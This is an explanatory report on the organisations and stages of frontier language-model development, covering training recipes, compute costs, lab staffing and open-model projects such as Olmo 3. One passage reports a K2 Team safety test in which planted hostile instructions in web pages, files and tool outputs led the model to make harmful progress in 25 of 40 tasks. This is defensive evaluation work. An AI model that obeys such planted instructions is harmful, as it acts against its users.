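# Where frontier AI researchers work: large laboratories, open-model projects, universities, start-ups and management

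## The stages of building a language model and the people who do them

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Small models have under a billion parameters, and the largest have more than a trillion. During training, a program feeds the network text, measures how far off its predictions are and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The best-known employers of the people who do this work are the frontier laboratories, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Universities, non-profit institutes and start-ups employ them too. These organizations differ greatly in budget and secrecy, but they all follow nearly the same stages in the same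 order.

Researchers measure compute, the amount of calculation a job takes, in hours on a given chip or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, because each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token the model reads. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, applies this formula to Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. With 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens, the formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate based on the 1.72 million chip-hours that Meta reported is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8% less.

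### From raw text to a released model

The fullest accounts of how language models are built come from projects that publish nearly everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, documents models of 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle.

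Teams start by collecting web pages, program code and scientific papers, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding what share of the data each source should have. Ettinger and colleagues built a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text. Roughly 10 trillion of the K2 Team's tokens are synthetic, meaning that language models generated them. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's guide to how it trained the small open model SmolLM3, argues that data curation matters more than anything except how often a team gets to train. It also warns that intuition is a poor guide to choosing data. For example, a large archive of scientific papers can make small models worse because the writing is so specialised and narrow in style.

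So teams first run ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one ingredient of a training recipe to measure its effect, usually on a model small enough to train with little compute. Hugging Face's engineers follow a rule they call derisking: they change a working recipe only after a test has shown that the change helps, or that it brings some other benefit, such as lower memory use, with acceptable drawbacks.

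The K2 Team used small trials to choose a batch size, the amount of text a model reads between two updates of its parameters. Its target for the largest model was 67 million tokens, close to the figure for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The team trained miniature models of three widths, each with a scaled-down version of that batch and again with a batch about half as large. For each combination it tried nine learning rates, which set how far an update moves the parameters, and kept the best result. Halving the batch cut the final training error by between 2.7% and 5.1%. On text held back from training, the error fell by at most 1.1%, and at one width it rose very slightly. The team chose the smaller batch, 34 million tokens. These results are thin support for a setting used in a run of 15 trillion tokens, but a full-size comparison would have meant doing the run twice.

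Trials like these use experimental compute, which is separate from the compute for the final run. For SmolLM3, ablations and debugging took more than 160,000 hours of chip time, over half as much as the final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blog post about the playbook.

Small trials are worth the money only if their results carry over to large models. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute, and teams fit similar formulas for training settings such as the learning rate. The K2 Team found that the best learning rate falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large needs about half the rate. In a well-known 2022 study of scaling laws, Hoffmann and colleagues found that roughly 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget. Developers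 now use far more. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that they accept a larger training bill in exchange for a model that is cheaper to run. The K2 Team trained its 7-billion-parameter model on about 22 trillion tokens, some 3,000 per parameter.

Small-scale results sometimes fail to hold at full size. Hugging Face's engineers saw promising ones disappear, and they restarted the SmolLM3 run after a trillion tokens. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that low-compute proxy measures, such as how well an unfinished model predicts text, did not reliably forecast the model's quality after the later stages of training. The researchers therefore gave all their candidates the same later training before comparing them. Researchers without the resources for this extra step have to rely on the proxy measures.

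Pretraining is the first full-scale stage and usually takes most of the compute. The model learns to predict text from a very large collection and picks up most of its knowledge in the process. Ettinger and colleagues took about 56 days to make their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. Pretraining, broadly defined, took about 47 of those days. They estimate the total cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour, excluding the research that produced the training recipe.

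Engineers keep a training run going when machines crash or the training error jumps without warning. The K2 Team's software saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, about every 250 updates. A monitor restarts the run or returns it to an earlier checkpoint when the error becomes abnormal. Other engineers work out how to spread a model over many chips.

Many teams now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but it generally means a shorter training run on more specialised material, such as code and mathematics, mixed with some general text. The K2 Team also used it to increase the length of text its flagship model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Ettinger and colleagues include midtraining in their 47 days.

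Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but is generally not yet suited to practical applications, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Post-training turns it into a usable assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcome, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its flagship this way, in areas such as search and tool use, then merged their weights into one model in a few minutes and filled the remaining gaps with more examples. Post-training has a different rhythm from pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, and all of it took about nine days.

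Evaluators test a model throughout its development to track progress and catch anything that has become worse. They run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and data teams try to keep those questions out of the training text. Safety tests can affect how a developer recommends using a model. In one set of 40 tasks, the K2 Team planted hostile instructions in the web pages, files and tool outputs that its flagship model would read. The model made usable progress towards the harmful goal in 25 of the 40 tasks, and the team concluded that the results did not support unattended use.

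At release, the developer decides what outsiders can access. An application programming interface (API) lets them send requests to the model and read its replies. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download, though the developer may withhold the data and training code. Fully open models, such as Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, also come with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Most leading developers release much less. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API and released no training code for 80. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the average score on an index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in a year.

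### Five jobs

The K2 Team lists its contributors by workstream, such as pretraining data, post-training data, infrastructure and evaluation, and many people appear under more than one. A researcher's employer often affects their work more than the stage they work on, because the employer supplies the compute and sets the rules on publishing.

Researchers at a large laboratory train models on the company's own cluster and keep much of what they learn confidential. Open-model developers build models that other people can download, and they work at an institute, a company or a looser collaboration. Professors and students at universities mostly produce papers, and if they train a model, it is often a means to an end. Start-up researchers work at a young company that still has to find a product and funding. Research managers decide which research a group does, who does it and how much compute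 those people get.

Management is a role that large laboratories, open-model projects, universities and start-ups all need someone to fill. The K2-Horizon project credits Zhengzhong Liu, with Eric Xing, for concept, design and leadership, and also lists Liu under pretraining data, post-training data, training infrastructure and evaluation. The kinds of employer overlap too, since Liu's team works at a university and its main product is a family of fully open models. One person can easily fit two or three of the five categories in this report's title.

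Engineers at companies that release open weights are harder to classify. Epoch AI lists Llama 2, for example, as an industry model with downloadable weights, some restrictions on use, and unreleased training code. Its engineers had access to a large company's compute and confidential information, but they also built a model that thousands of outsiders could examine in detail. It seems best to label them both "large laboratory", for their working conditions, and "open-model development", for what they released. The second label should not suggest that such engineers are free to explain the training data.

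A founder who still runs experiments both works for a start-up and manages research. Such founders are probably common in small companies, because a project's core technical team can be tiny. Hugging Face's engineers think that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, Meta's 2024 successor to Llama 2. In a team of three, whoever chooses the experiments will usually run some of them too. A survey that allows only one answer would record such a founder under start-ups or management, but not both.

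A professor's part-time company post counts in full when judging what the professor knows, since a day a week inside a laboratory may be enough to see how it trains its models. In statistics, the classification depends on a counting rule, which can change the result a lot. Epoch AI calls a model an industry–academia collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from each sector. Of Olmo 3's 67 authors, 43 list only Ai2 as their affiliation, 8 list only a university, and 16 list both. If those 16 count only as Ai2 staff, universities supplied 12% of the authors; if they also count as university staff, the share is 36%. Ai2 is a non-profit, so the rule does not strictly apply to it, but at a company the same author list could fall above or below the 30% threshold. An April 2026 version of a chart by Our World in Data, a research publisher that redraws Epoch AI's figures, refers to authors'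 "primary affiliations". That would settle how to count people with two affiliations if author lists showed which was primary, but Olmo 3's does not.

### What the sector figures count

The underlying data come from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), which its staff still update. They mark a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a training cost above $1 million (or 1% of the most expensive model's cost, if that is higher), the best performance on a recognised task, or historical significance, and they may add comparable cases at their discretion. "Frontier" is a much narrower label, for models that were near the top by training compute when they came out. One page of the documentation sets the cutoff at the top ten and another at the top five.

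Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, to industry. Five were collaborations between industry and academia, one came from academia alone, and two fell under "other". Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives industry's share as nearly 90% for 2024, up from 60% for 2023. Figures from different editions do not match exactly because Epoch AI keeps adding old models as well as new ones, but these additions are unlikely to reverse industry's large lead.

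The sector labels are less exact than the 30% rule suggests. Epoch AI fills them in automatically from the organisations listed for each model. Of the 3,731 models in its database, 3,629 have a sector label but only 2,713 have a list of authors, so at least 916 labels cannot be based on a count of listed authors. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) also combines some of the mixed categories that Epoch AI keeps separate, which matters when comparing charts.

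Even with perfect labels, the 91.6% share of models would not be the share of researchers, because each model counts once, whatever the size of its team. Llama 2, which has 68 listed authors, counts the same as a model made by three people would. The count also gives more weight to organisations that release often. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025, but the tally doesn't show whether 19 teams made them or one group did. It can miss university staff too. Stanford HAI's separate tally by organisation credits Tsinghua University with four notable models in 2025 and the University of Illinois with three, but only one model that year is classed as academic, so the others must be in different categories.

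The criteria favour rich organisations because an expensive training run can be enough to qualify a model as notable. Much research never produces a notable model, so a researcher could spend a career on it without appearing in the count. Epoch AI gives *Scaling scaling laws with board games* as an example of work it leaves out. That paper used small models to study how performance changes with scale.

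Publications give nearly the opposite picture. Stanford HAI found that academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%. These shares don't measure how many people work in each sector either, because one person may write ten papers in a year and another, at a company that doesn't publish its methods, may write none. Finding out where researchers work requires tracking individuals, for instance through the first jobs of new PhD graduates or through career histories.

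## Training models at the large laboratories

Researchers at a large laboratory usually start from the recipe for the previous model (its data mix, network design, learning rate and many smaller settings). Much of their work is proposing changes to that recipe and finding out which ones help. For example, a researcher on a data team might propose raising the share of program code in the training text from 10% to 20%, because they think the next model would reason better. A change has to pass a long series of tests before it reaches a model that customers use.

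### From an idea to the main run

The researcher starts with an ablation, training two small models that differ only in the share of code in their training data. Two runs of the same recipe give slightly different results because each starts from different random parameters, so the researcher repeats the comparison before believing in a small gain. Many ideas are probably dropped at this stage, before the laboratory has spent much on them, and hardly anyone hears of them.

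If the gain holds up, the researcher tries the change on larger models. Developers seldom publish the rule they use here, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains one. The Beam team tests every change to its pretraining recipe on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. It first trains the unchanged recipe at each size and fits a scaling law to the results. When a changed recipe reaches a lower error, the team uses that law to calculate how much compute the unchanged recipe would have needed to match it. In an invented example, the unchanged recipe reaches an error of 2.50 with 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.48 with 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A changed recipe that reaches 2.48 with 10²⁰ FLOP is then 1.2 times as efficient.

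The team accepts a change if it reliably improves efficiency at every model size, without making training less stable or lowering scores on later evaluations. It applies the same standard to data, training methods and numerics (the number formats the chips use for arithmetic). The trend across sizes matters more than any single result. If the efficiency ratio falls from 1.2 on the smallest models to 1.1 and then 1.03 on larger ones, the change will probably bring no benefit in the main run, which may use thousands of times as much compute.

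Small trials can easily hide a complication of adding more code. Say the laboratory has one trillion tokens of good code and plans to train on 15 trillion tokens in all. If code makes up 20% of the main run, the model needs three trillion tokens of it and will read each file about three times, and repeated text generally teaches a model less than new text. A trial of 15 billion tokens needs only three billion tokens of code and would never repeat any, so the extra code would look more useful in the trial than it would turn out to be in the main run. The Beam team addresses this by limiting the small models' data in proportion. In this example, the small model would get one billion tokens of code and would also have to read them three times.

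Results from the ladder also let a team forecast the error of a much larger run. The large laboratories keep the accuracy of their forecasts private, but the scaling laws in *ArchSpace* (2026), a project that records research on model architectures, predicted the error of runs beyond the fitted range to within 0.33% on average. With the invented numbers above, a 0.33% difference in error corresponds to about 8% more compute, so even a forecast this accurate could not by itself confirm an idea that saves 5% of compute. The *ArchSpace* runs also barely tested the part of the formula that deals with learning rate and batch size.

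The people who lead the main run then decide which of the accepted changes to include. They have to consider the changes together, because two that help separately may interfere with each other. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic and was previously at DeepMind, has described the main run as a bet. In a podcast remark quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he said a laboratory wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before committing the compute.

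Training a frontier model can occupy a huge cluster for months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. That is about 40 to 100 times as many chips as Ai2 used for its largest Olmo 3 model. According to Epoch AI, training times for frontier models have increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Researchers who have a good idea a week after training starts may have to wait for the next model to use it.

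Some changes pass on the ladder and then fail for reasons unrelated to learning, such as needing too much memory or leaving chips idle while data moves between them. OpenAI's researchers worked with the infrastructure teams to choose the shape of GPT-4.5's network and the settings of its optimizer, according to a summary of OpenAI's account of the run by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking experiments. *GPT 4.5*, an outsider's page of notes on the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained the model on precisely the same stack of hardware and software as GPT-4.

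Once the run is under way, engineers watch for crashes and for faults that do damage without causing a crash. One bug in the GPT-4.5 run involved torch.sum, a standard function for adding up numbers. It appeared rarely and silently produced wrong results. According to Weights & Biases, the engineers needed a great deal of debugging to isolate it. Such faults also make it harder to learn from the run, because if the model falls short of its forecast, the cause might be the extra code or an undiscovered bug.

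The base model then goes to the post-training team. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 (2025), which describes how the company trained and tested the model, lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and "new supervision techniques" that the introduction doesn't explain. Josh McGrath, who moved from pretraining data to post-training at OpenAI, discusses this stage in Latent Space's *From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025). According to the episode's description, the real innovation lies more in data quality and in how far a team can trust its training signal than in new optimization methods. A signal is trustworthy if the answers that score well are actually good. Our researcher's change can still lose its value at this stage, since post-training may teach all the coding skill that the extra pretraining data was supposed to supply.

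The finished model then goes to the evaluators. OpenAI's evaluators found no significant increase in safety risk with GPT-4.5. By this stage it is hard to trace a result, good or bad, to any single change, because so many were made together.

Laboratories publish few of their failures, so nobody outside can say what share of ideas is lost at each stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one failure in moving from small models to large ones. In April 2026 the company published an experiment in which AI agents, running on its model Claude, studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0% (what the weak supervisor could do alone) to 100% (what the strong model could do after training on correct answers). Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the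 result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, a problem that researchers with only the small models would have had little reason to suspect.

### How finely the work is divided

By now a data researcher, the people who maintain the ladder, the leaders of the run, the engineers who keep it going, a post-training team and the evaluators have all dealt with the extra code. Contributor lists suggest that the work is divided even more finely. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 credits people under headings such as "hardware correctness", "distributed training infrastructure" and "training run babysitting". DeepMind's paper on Gopher, a language model it announced in 2021, has more than 60 authors, as the reference list of *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows. Jordan Hoffmann, who led the 2022 scaling-law study, is listed fifth.

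A plain list of authors does not show how much each person did, and the laboratories now often publish no list. The GPT-4.5 system card, for example, names only "OpenAI" as its author. A contributor who spent a year on hardware correctness would have learned a lot about faulty chips but perhaps very little about why the data team chose its mix of training data.

Training a model seems to require a large team mainly the first time. Weights & Biases reports that, with the systems built for GPT-4.5, OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people than it originally needed. Most of the original effort had gone into finding out what works.

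### Where the money goes

Similarly, the compute for a final training run costs much less than the compute used to work out its recipe. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, or about $480 million out of $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

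The $5 billion figure is uncertain. Epoch AI derived it from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. It also estimated the cost of the final runs, most of which comes from GPT-4.5. The geometric means of its ranges for cluster size, duration and price per chip-hour give about $390 million for that model. With all three at the top of their ranges, its cost would be nearly $1.2 billion. Even then, final runs would make up only about a quarter of R&D compute, so the main conclusion still seems to hold.

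Final training runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, which published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax, which spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year, and 12.3% for Z.ai, which spent $216 million. They expected higher shares at companies behind the frontier, because these can copy what already works and skip some of the exploring. Only MiniMax fits that expectation, and three companies are too few to settle it. The share was much higher for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, whose final run took nearly two-thirds of the chip time that the team reported.

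These shares are based on dollars spent. Experiments probably account for a somewhat lower share of the computation, because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more waiting and more failed jobs.

Outsiders who track only final training runs can misjudge how much compute a company is putting into development. OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

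Staff cost less than hardware, in spite of the famous salaries. Epoch AI has broken down the operating costs of three companies, although its figures for Anthropic rely on press reports and do not separate staff from other expenses:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4,100 million (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
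| Compute for serving customers | $2,700 million (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | included in "other" | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | $2,900 million (30%) | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

Anthropic's filings for its own stock market listing give firmer and much larger numbers for 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

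Josh You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Kabir (2026) reports employee compensation of $1.7 billion for the same quarter in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. Anthropic therefore spent almost six times as much on compute and infrastructure as on employees. Kabir's average of $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year, implies a staff of about 5,300. This average covers everyone from researchers to lawyers, so it is a poor guide to what a researcher earns.

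With costs like these, a researcher's idea has to compete for the chips that research managers hand out, as well as for attention.

### Daily work when agents write the code

Until recently, our researcher would have written the code for the first trial by hand or pasted it together from a chatbot's suggestions. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review its work. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. Another said that humans have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

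Agents also do some of the troubleshooting. When a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would normally have needed two to three days.

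Delays now occur at other stages, such as code review. Engineers at Anthropic produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so the company has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change first. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Our researcher can try ten different shares of code with hardly more effort than two, although this uses five times as much compute. It is harder to decide which results to believe and whether the question was worth asking.

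Anthropic has tested how well its models make such choices, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. A model saw only the work up to that point and was asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better plan. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic has released several newer models since.

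One employee recalled that work used to depend on small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script working, and that each favour created "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, but people now ask each other for less. Another employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". By doing favours and debugging, staff presumably also learned what other people were working on and how the systems behaved. If agents now do most of that work, new employees may learn less from a year at a laboratory than their predecessors did, even though they run more experiments.

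### What insiders know

Staff at large laboratories still learn things that are very hard to learn elsewhere. They see which improvements from small experiments hold up in training runs on tens of thousands of chips. They hear about failed ideas, which papers rarely mention and which account for a good part of R&D spending. They can also see private evaluations, whose questions are less likely than those of public benchmarks to have leaked into the training data.

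Staff at the large laboratories may use models that nobody outside has tried. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its release, and the company's chart of code output marks the dates of internal access and release separately. An employee who predicted between those dates that AI would soon manage a certain task might already have seen the model do it.

Large laboratories never release some of the models they train, and Denain and Wu list training these models among the uses of R&D compute. Anyone who judges the state of AI from public models alone is therefore somewhat out of date, and outsiders cannot easily estimate by how much.

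Researchers at the large laboratories almost certainly know more than outsiders about how their own company's largest models behave. On other subjects their advantage is smaller, and sometimes they have none. Because the work is divided, most employees have no contact with most of the training process. They also know little about how rivals train their models. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, so researchers at Google and Anthropic had no official account of them either. Confidentiality rules limit what people can tell each other, although some knowledge spreads when they change jobs.

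Some well-informed outsiders doubt that the large laboratories have many secrets. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, argues that researchers change laboratories so often that no company will have a technology its rivals lack. He thinks companies differ in budget and hardware instead. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at Ai2, agrees that ideas move freely and adds that much depends on human effort and a company's culture. If they are right, the advantage of insiders is mostly that they see the results of expensive experiments some months before everyone else. That seems plausible for general methods, but neither man was speaking from inside a frontier laboratory, and they would not know about a well-kept secret.

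An insider and an outsider drew opposite conclusions from GPT-4.5. Hours before the release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model was proof that "we can continue the scaling paradigm". *GPT 4.5*, written by the outsider, calls the model a nail in the coffin for scaling laws, because it met with indifference and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon stopped talking about the imminent arrival of superintelligence. *GPT 4.5* also argues that the model was not good enough to justify its running costs, and notes that it was priced at 10 to 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o. Chen had a product to launch, but he could compare the result with OpenAI's private forecasts, so his word is worth more on whether the error had fallen as predicted. He had no special knowledge of whether the improvement justified the price, which was a question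 for customers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a business plan built on "closing the loop", meaning AI that develops its own successors, and notes the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Staff who say that such AI is close may be reporting what they see, but the value of their shares also depends on this plan.

Working inside a laboratory can also make it harder to judge how difficult a result would be to check without the company's tools. A researcher who can run ten trials in an afternoon, with agents to write the code and a series of baseline models already trained, may think a finding is easy to check when a university group would need months to repeat it. Colleagues with access to the same evidence can also disagree. Anthropic's engineers work in one codebase, and in May 2026 many of them thought Claude's code had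 become about as good as human code, but the company acknowledges that its staff did not fully agree.

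## Developing open models

Developers of open models do much the same work as staff at the large laboratories, but they have far fewer chips and publish some or all of their work. Non-profit and public projects make fully open models, while companies such as DeepSeek release open weights and usually a technical report. Many other developers adapt released models or maintain the software that the rest of the field uses for training, and never train a model from scratch themselves.

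### Who is active in late 2026

Ai2's Olmo is probably the best-documented fully open model, but Ai2 lost much of the team behind it in 2026. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, counts at least ten former Ai2 staff who joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team. They include Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and six researchers who worked on the previous Olmo's base model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on that model, names 18 people under base-model development, so Microsoft hired a third of them. Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo's post-training, had also left by June, as he explained in *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. Ai2's announcements from August to November include Olmo-core 3, a redesign of its training software for larger models, and projects on satellite images, climate and robots, but no new flagship Olmo.

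Marin began at Stanford University and joined the non-profit Open Athena in 2025. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that it has since grown from one full-time employee to ten. In August 2026 the team began training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. The team scheduled pretraining to end on 1 December. Anyone can follow the code, data recipe and training error online.

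Public money supports similar work in Europe. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre develop Apertus, and the Swiss AI Initiative announced version 1.5 in autumn 2026. OpenEuroLLM trains models for European languages on supercomputers in several countries. An earlier precedent for such projects is Pythia, which the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023 with its data and many intermediate checkpoints.

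The best-known companies that release model weights are the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). DeepSeek and the newer company Poolside released models in mid-2026, according to Interconnects. Poolside also published the full record of its model's attempts at the test tasks, which is unusual. These companies have commercial reasons to be open. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the company Arcee, argues that businesses want models they can audit and run on their own machines.

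Adapting a released model can be a large research project. In 2024, Lambert and his colleagues built Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3 base model and tried to beat Meta's own post-training. Hugging Face advises most teams to spend a few days building on an existing model before they consider pretraining their own.

The people who maintain shared software have influence well beyond the open projects. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, built its internal pretraining library from a copy of the public library TorchTitan. Hugging Face maintains a post-training library, TRL. The company's researchers experiment on a private copy, where they can add features quickly, and later move the useful ones into the public version.

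### Olmo 3, from web pages to finished model

Olmo 3 has 67 authors, 30 of whom were core contributors. The team developed the training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model, whose training run cost $2.75 million.

Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language removed about 85% of them. Removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion, which classifiers then sorted by topic and quality. In the final mix, web pages supply 76% of the tokens, scientific PDFs 14% and program code 7%, with smaller amounts of mathematics and encyclopedia text.

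To choose the shares, the team trained a "swarm" of tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and a different random mix of data. It used about five models per category, or roughly 120 for the 24 web topics. For each test task, the team fitted a formula that predicts performance from the mix. It then searched for the mix with the best predicted average, without repeating any category more than about four to seven times. Each tiny model read 3 billion tokens, so by the formula C = 6ND the 120 models needed about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model. In a check on models with a billion parameters, the new mix of web topics improved average performance but gave slightly worse results on 13 of 54 tasks.

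For midtraining, the team tested new datasets one at a time. It continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from the new dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model that had received 10 billion tokens of web text. The team ran 80 such tests on 25 sources of mathematics and kept five. It also ran five rounds of full-length trials, with 100 billion tokens each, to see how the chosen datasets worked together.

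These tests also caught a formatting mistake. Some chat data contained special markers for the start and end of each turn, which the model had not seen in pretraining. After training on them, the model kept printing the markers in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the grading program could no longer read the answers. The team replaced the markers with ordinary line breaks.

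The main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens. It took 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. The team then ran midtraining twice with different random seeds and merged the two models. The merged model scored 2.9 points higher in mathematics than one of them and 1.6 points higher than the other.

Post-training began with about 2.3 million worked examples. Much of the reasoning in them came from other developers' models, such as Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. When the team then trained Olmo to imitate answers from Alibaba's Qwen 3, Olmo got worse. The same answers helped once the team paired each with a poor answer from a tiny Qwen model and trained Olmo to prefer the better one.

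In the reinforcement learning stage, Olmo attempted roughly 100,000 problems in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Generating answers took far more compute than training on them. Twenty machines generated answers while eight did the training, and those eight spent three-quarters of their time waiting. After the first release, the Olmo team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 72.5 to 78.1. Performance was still improving when the team stopped because it was short of compute.

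Evaluation used 10–20% of the compute while the team was developing the post-training recipe. The researchers repeated each test to see how much the score varied by chance. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 0.2 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, so a one-point gain on GPQA means little. They also held back four base-model benchmarks until release to check that they had not tuned the recipe to the others.

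The finished Olmo beat Qwen 3 32B on AIME 2025, by 78.1 to 70.9, but lost on the coding test LiveCodeBench, by 83.3 to 90.2. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Olmo used about a sixth as many training tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates Olmo's efficiency, because Olmo was trained on answers from Qwen models and the count leaves out the tokens used to train those models.

### Faults and repairs

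The Olmo 3 paper mentions crashes and an unstable cluster only briefly. Hugging Face gives much more detail about what went wrong with SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The company's engineers trained it on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 H100 chips for about a month.

Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply. The dataset took up 24 terabytes, and the shared storage was so full that it kept moving parts of the data elsewhere. The engineers copied the whole dataset to every machine and kept a spare machine ready with its own copy. But the slowdowns continued, even in a test on a single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. This time the cause was the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model. It built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so the problem had not appeared in the short trials.

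The training error became noisy after the engineers switched to an older data loader. The loader read long files from start to finish, so one bad file could fill a whole batch. The engineers reshuffled the data and restarted.

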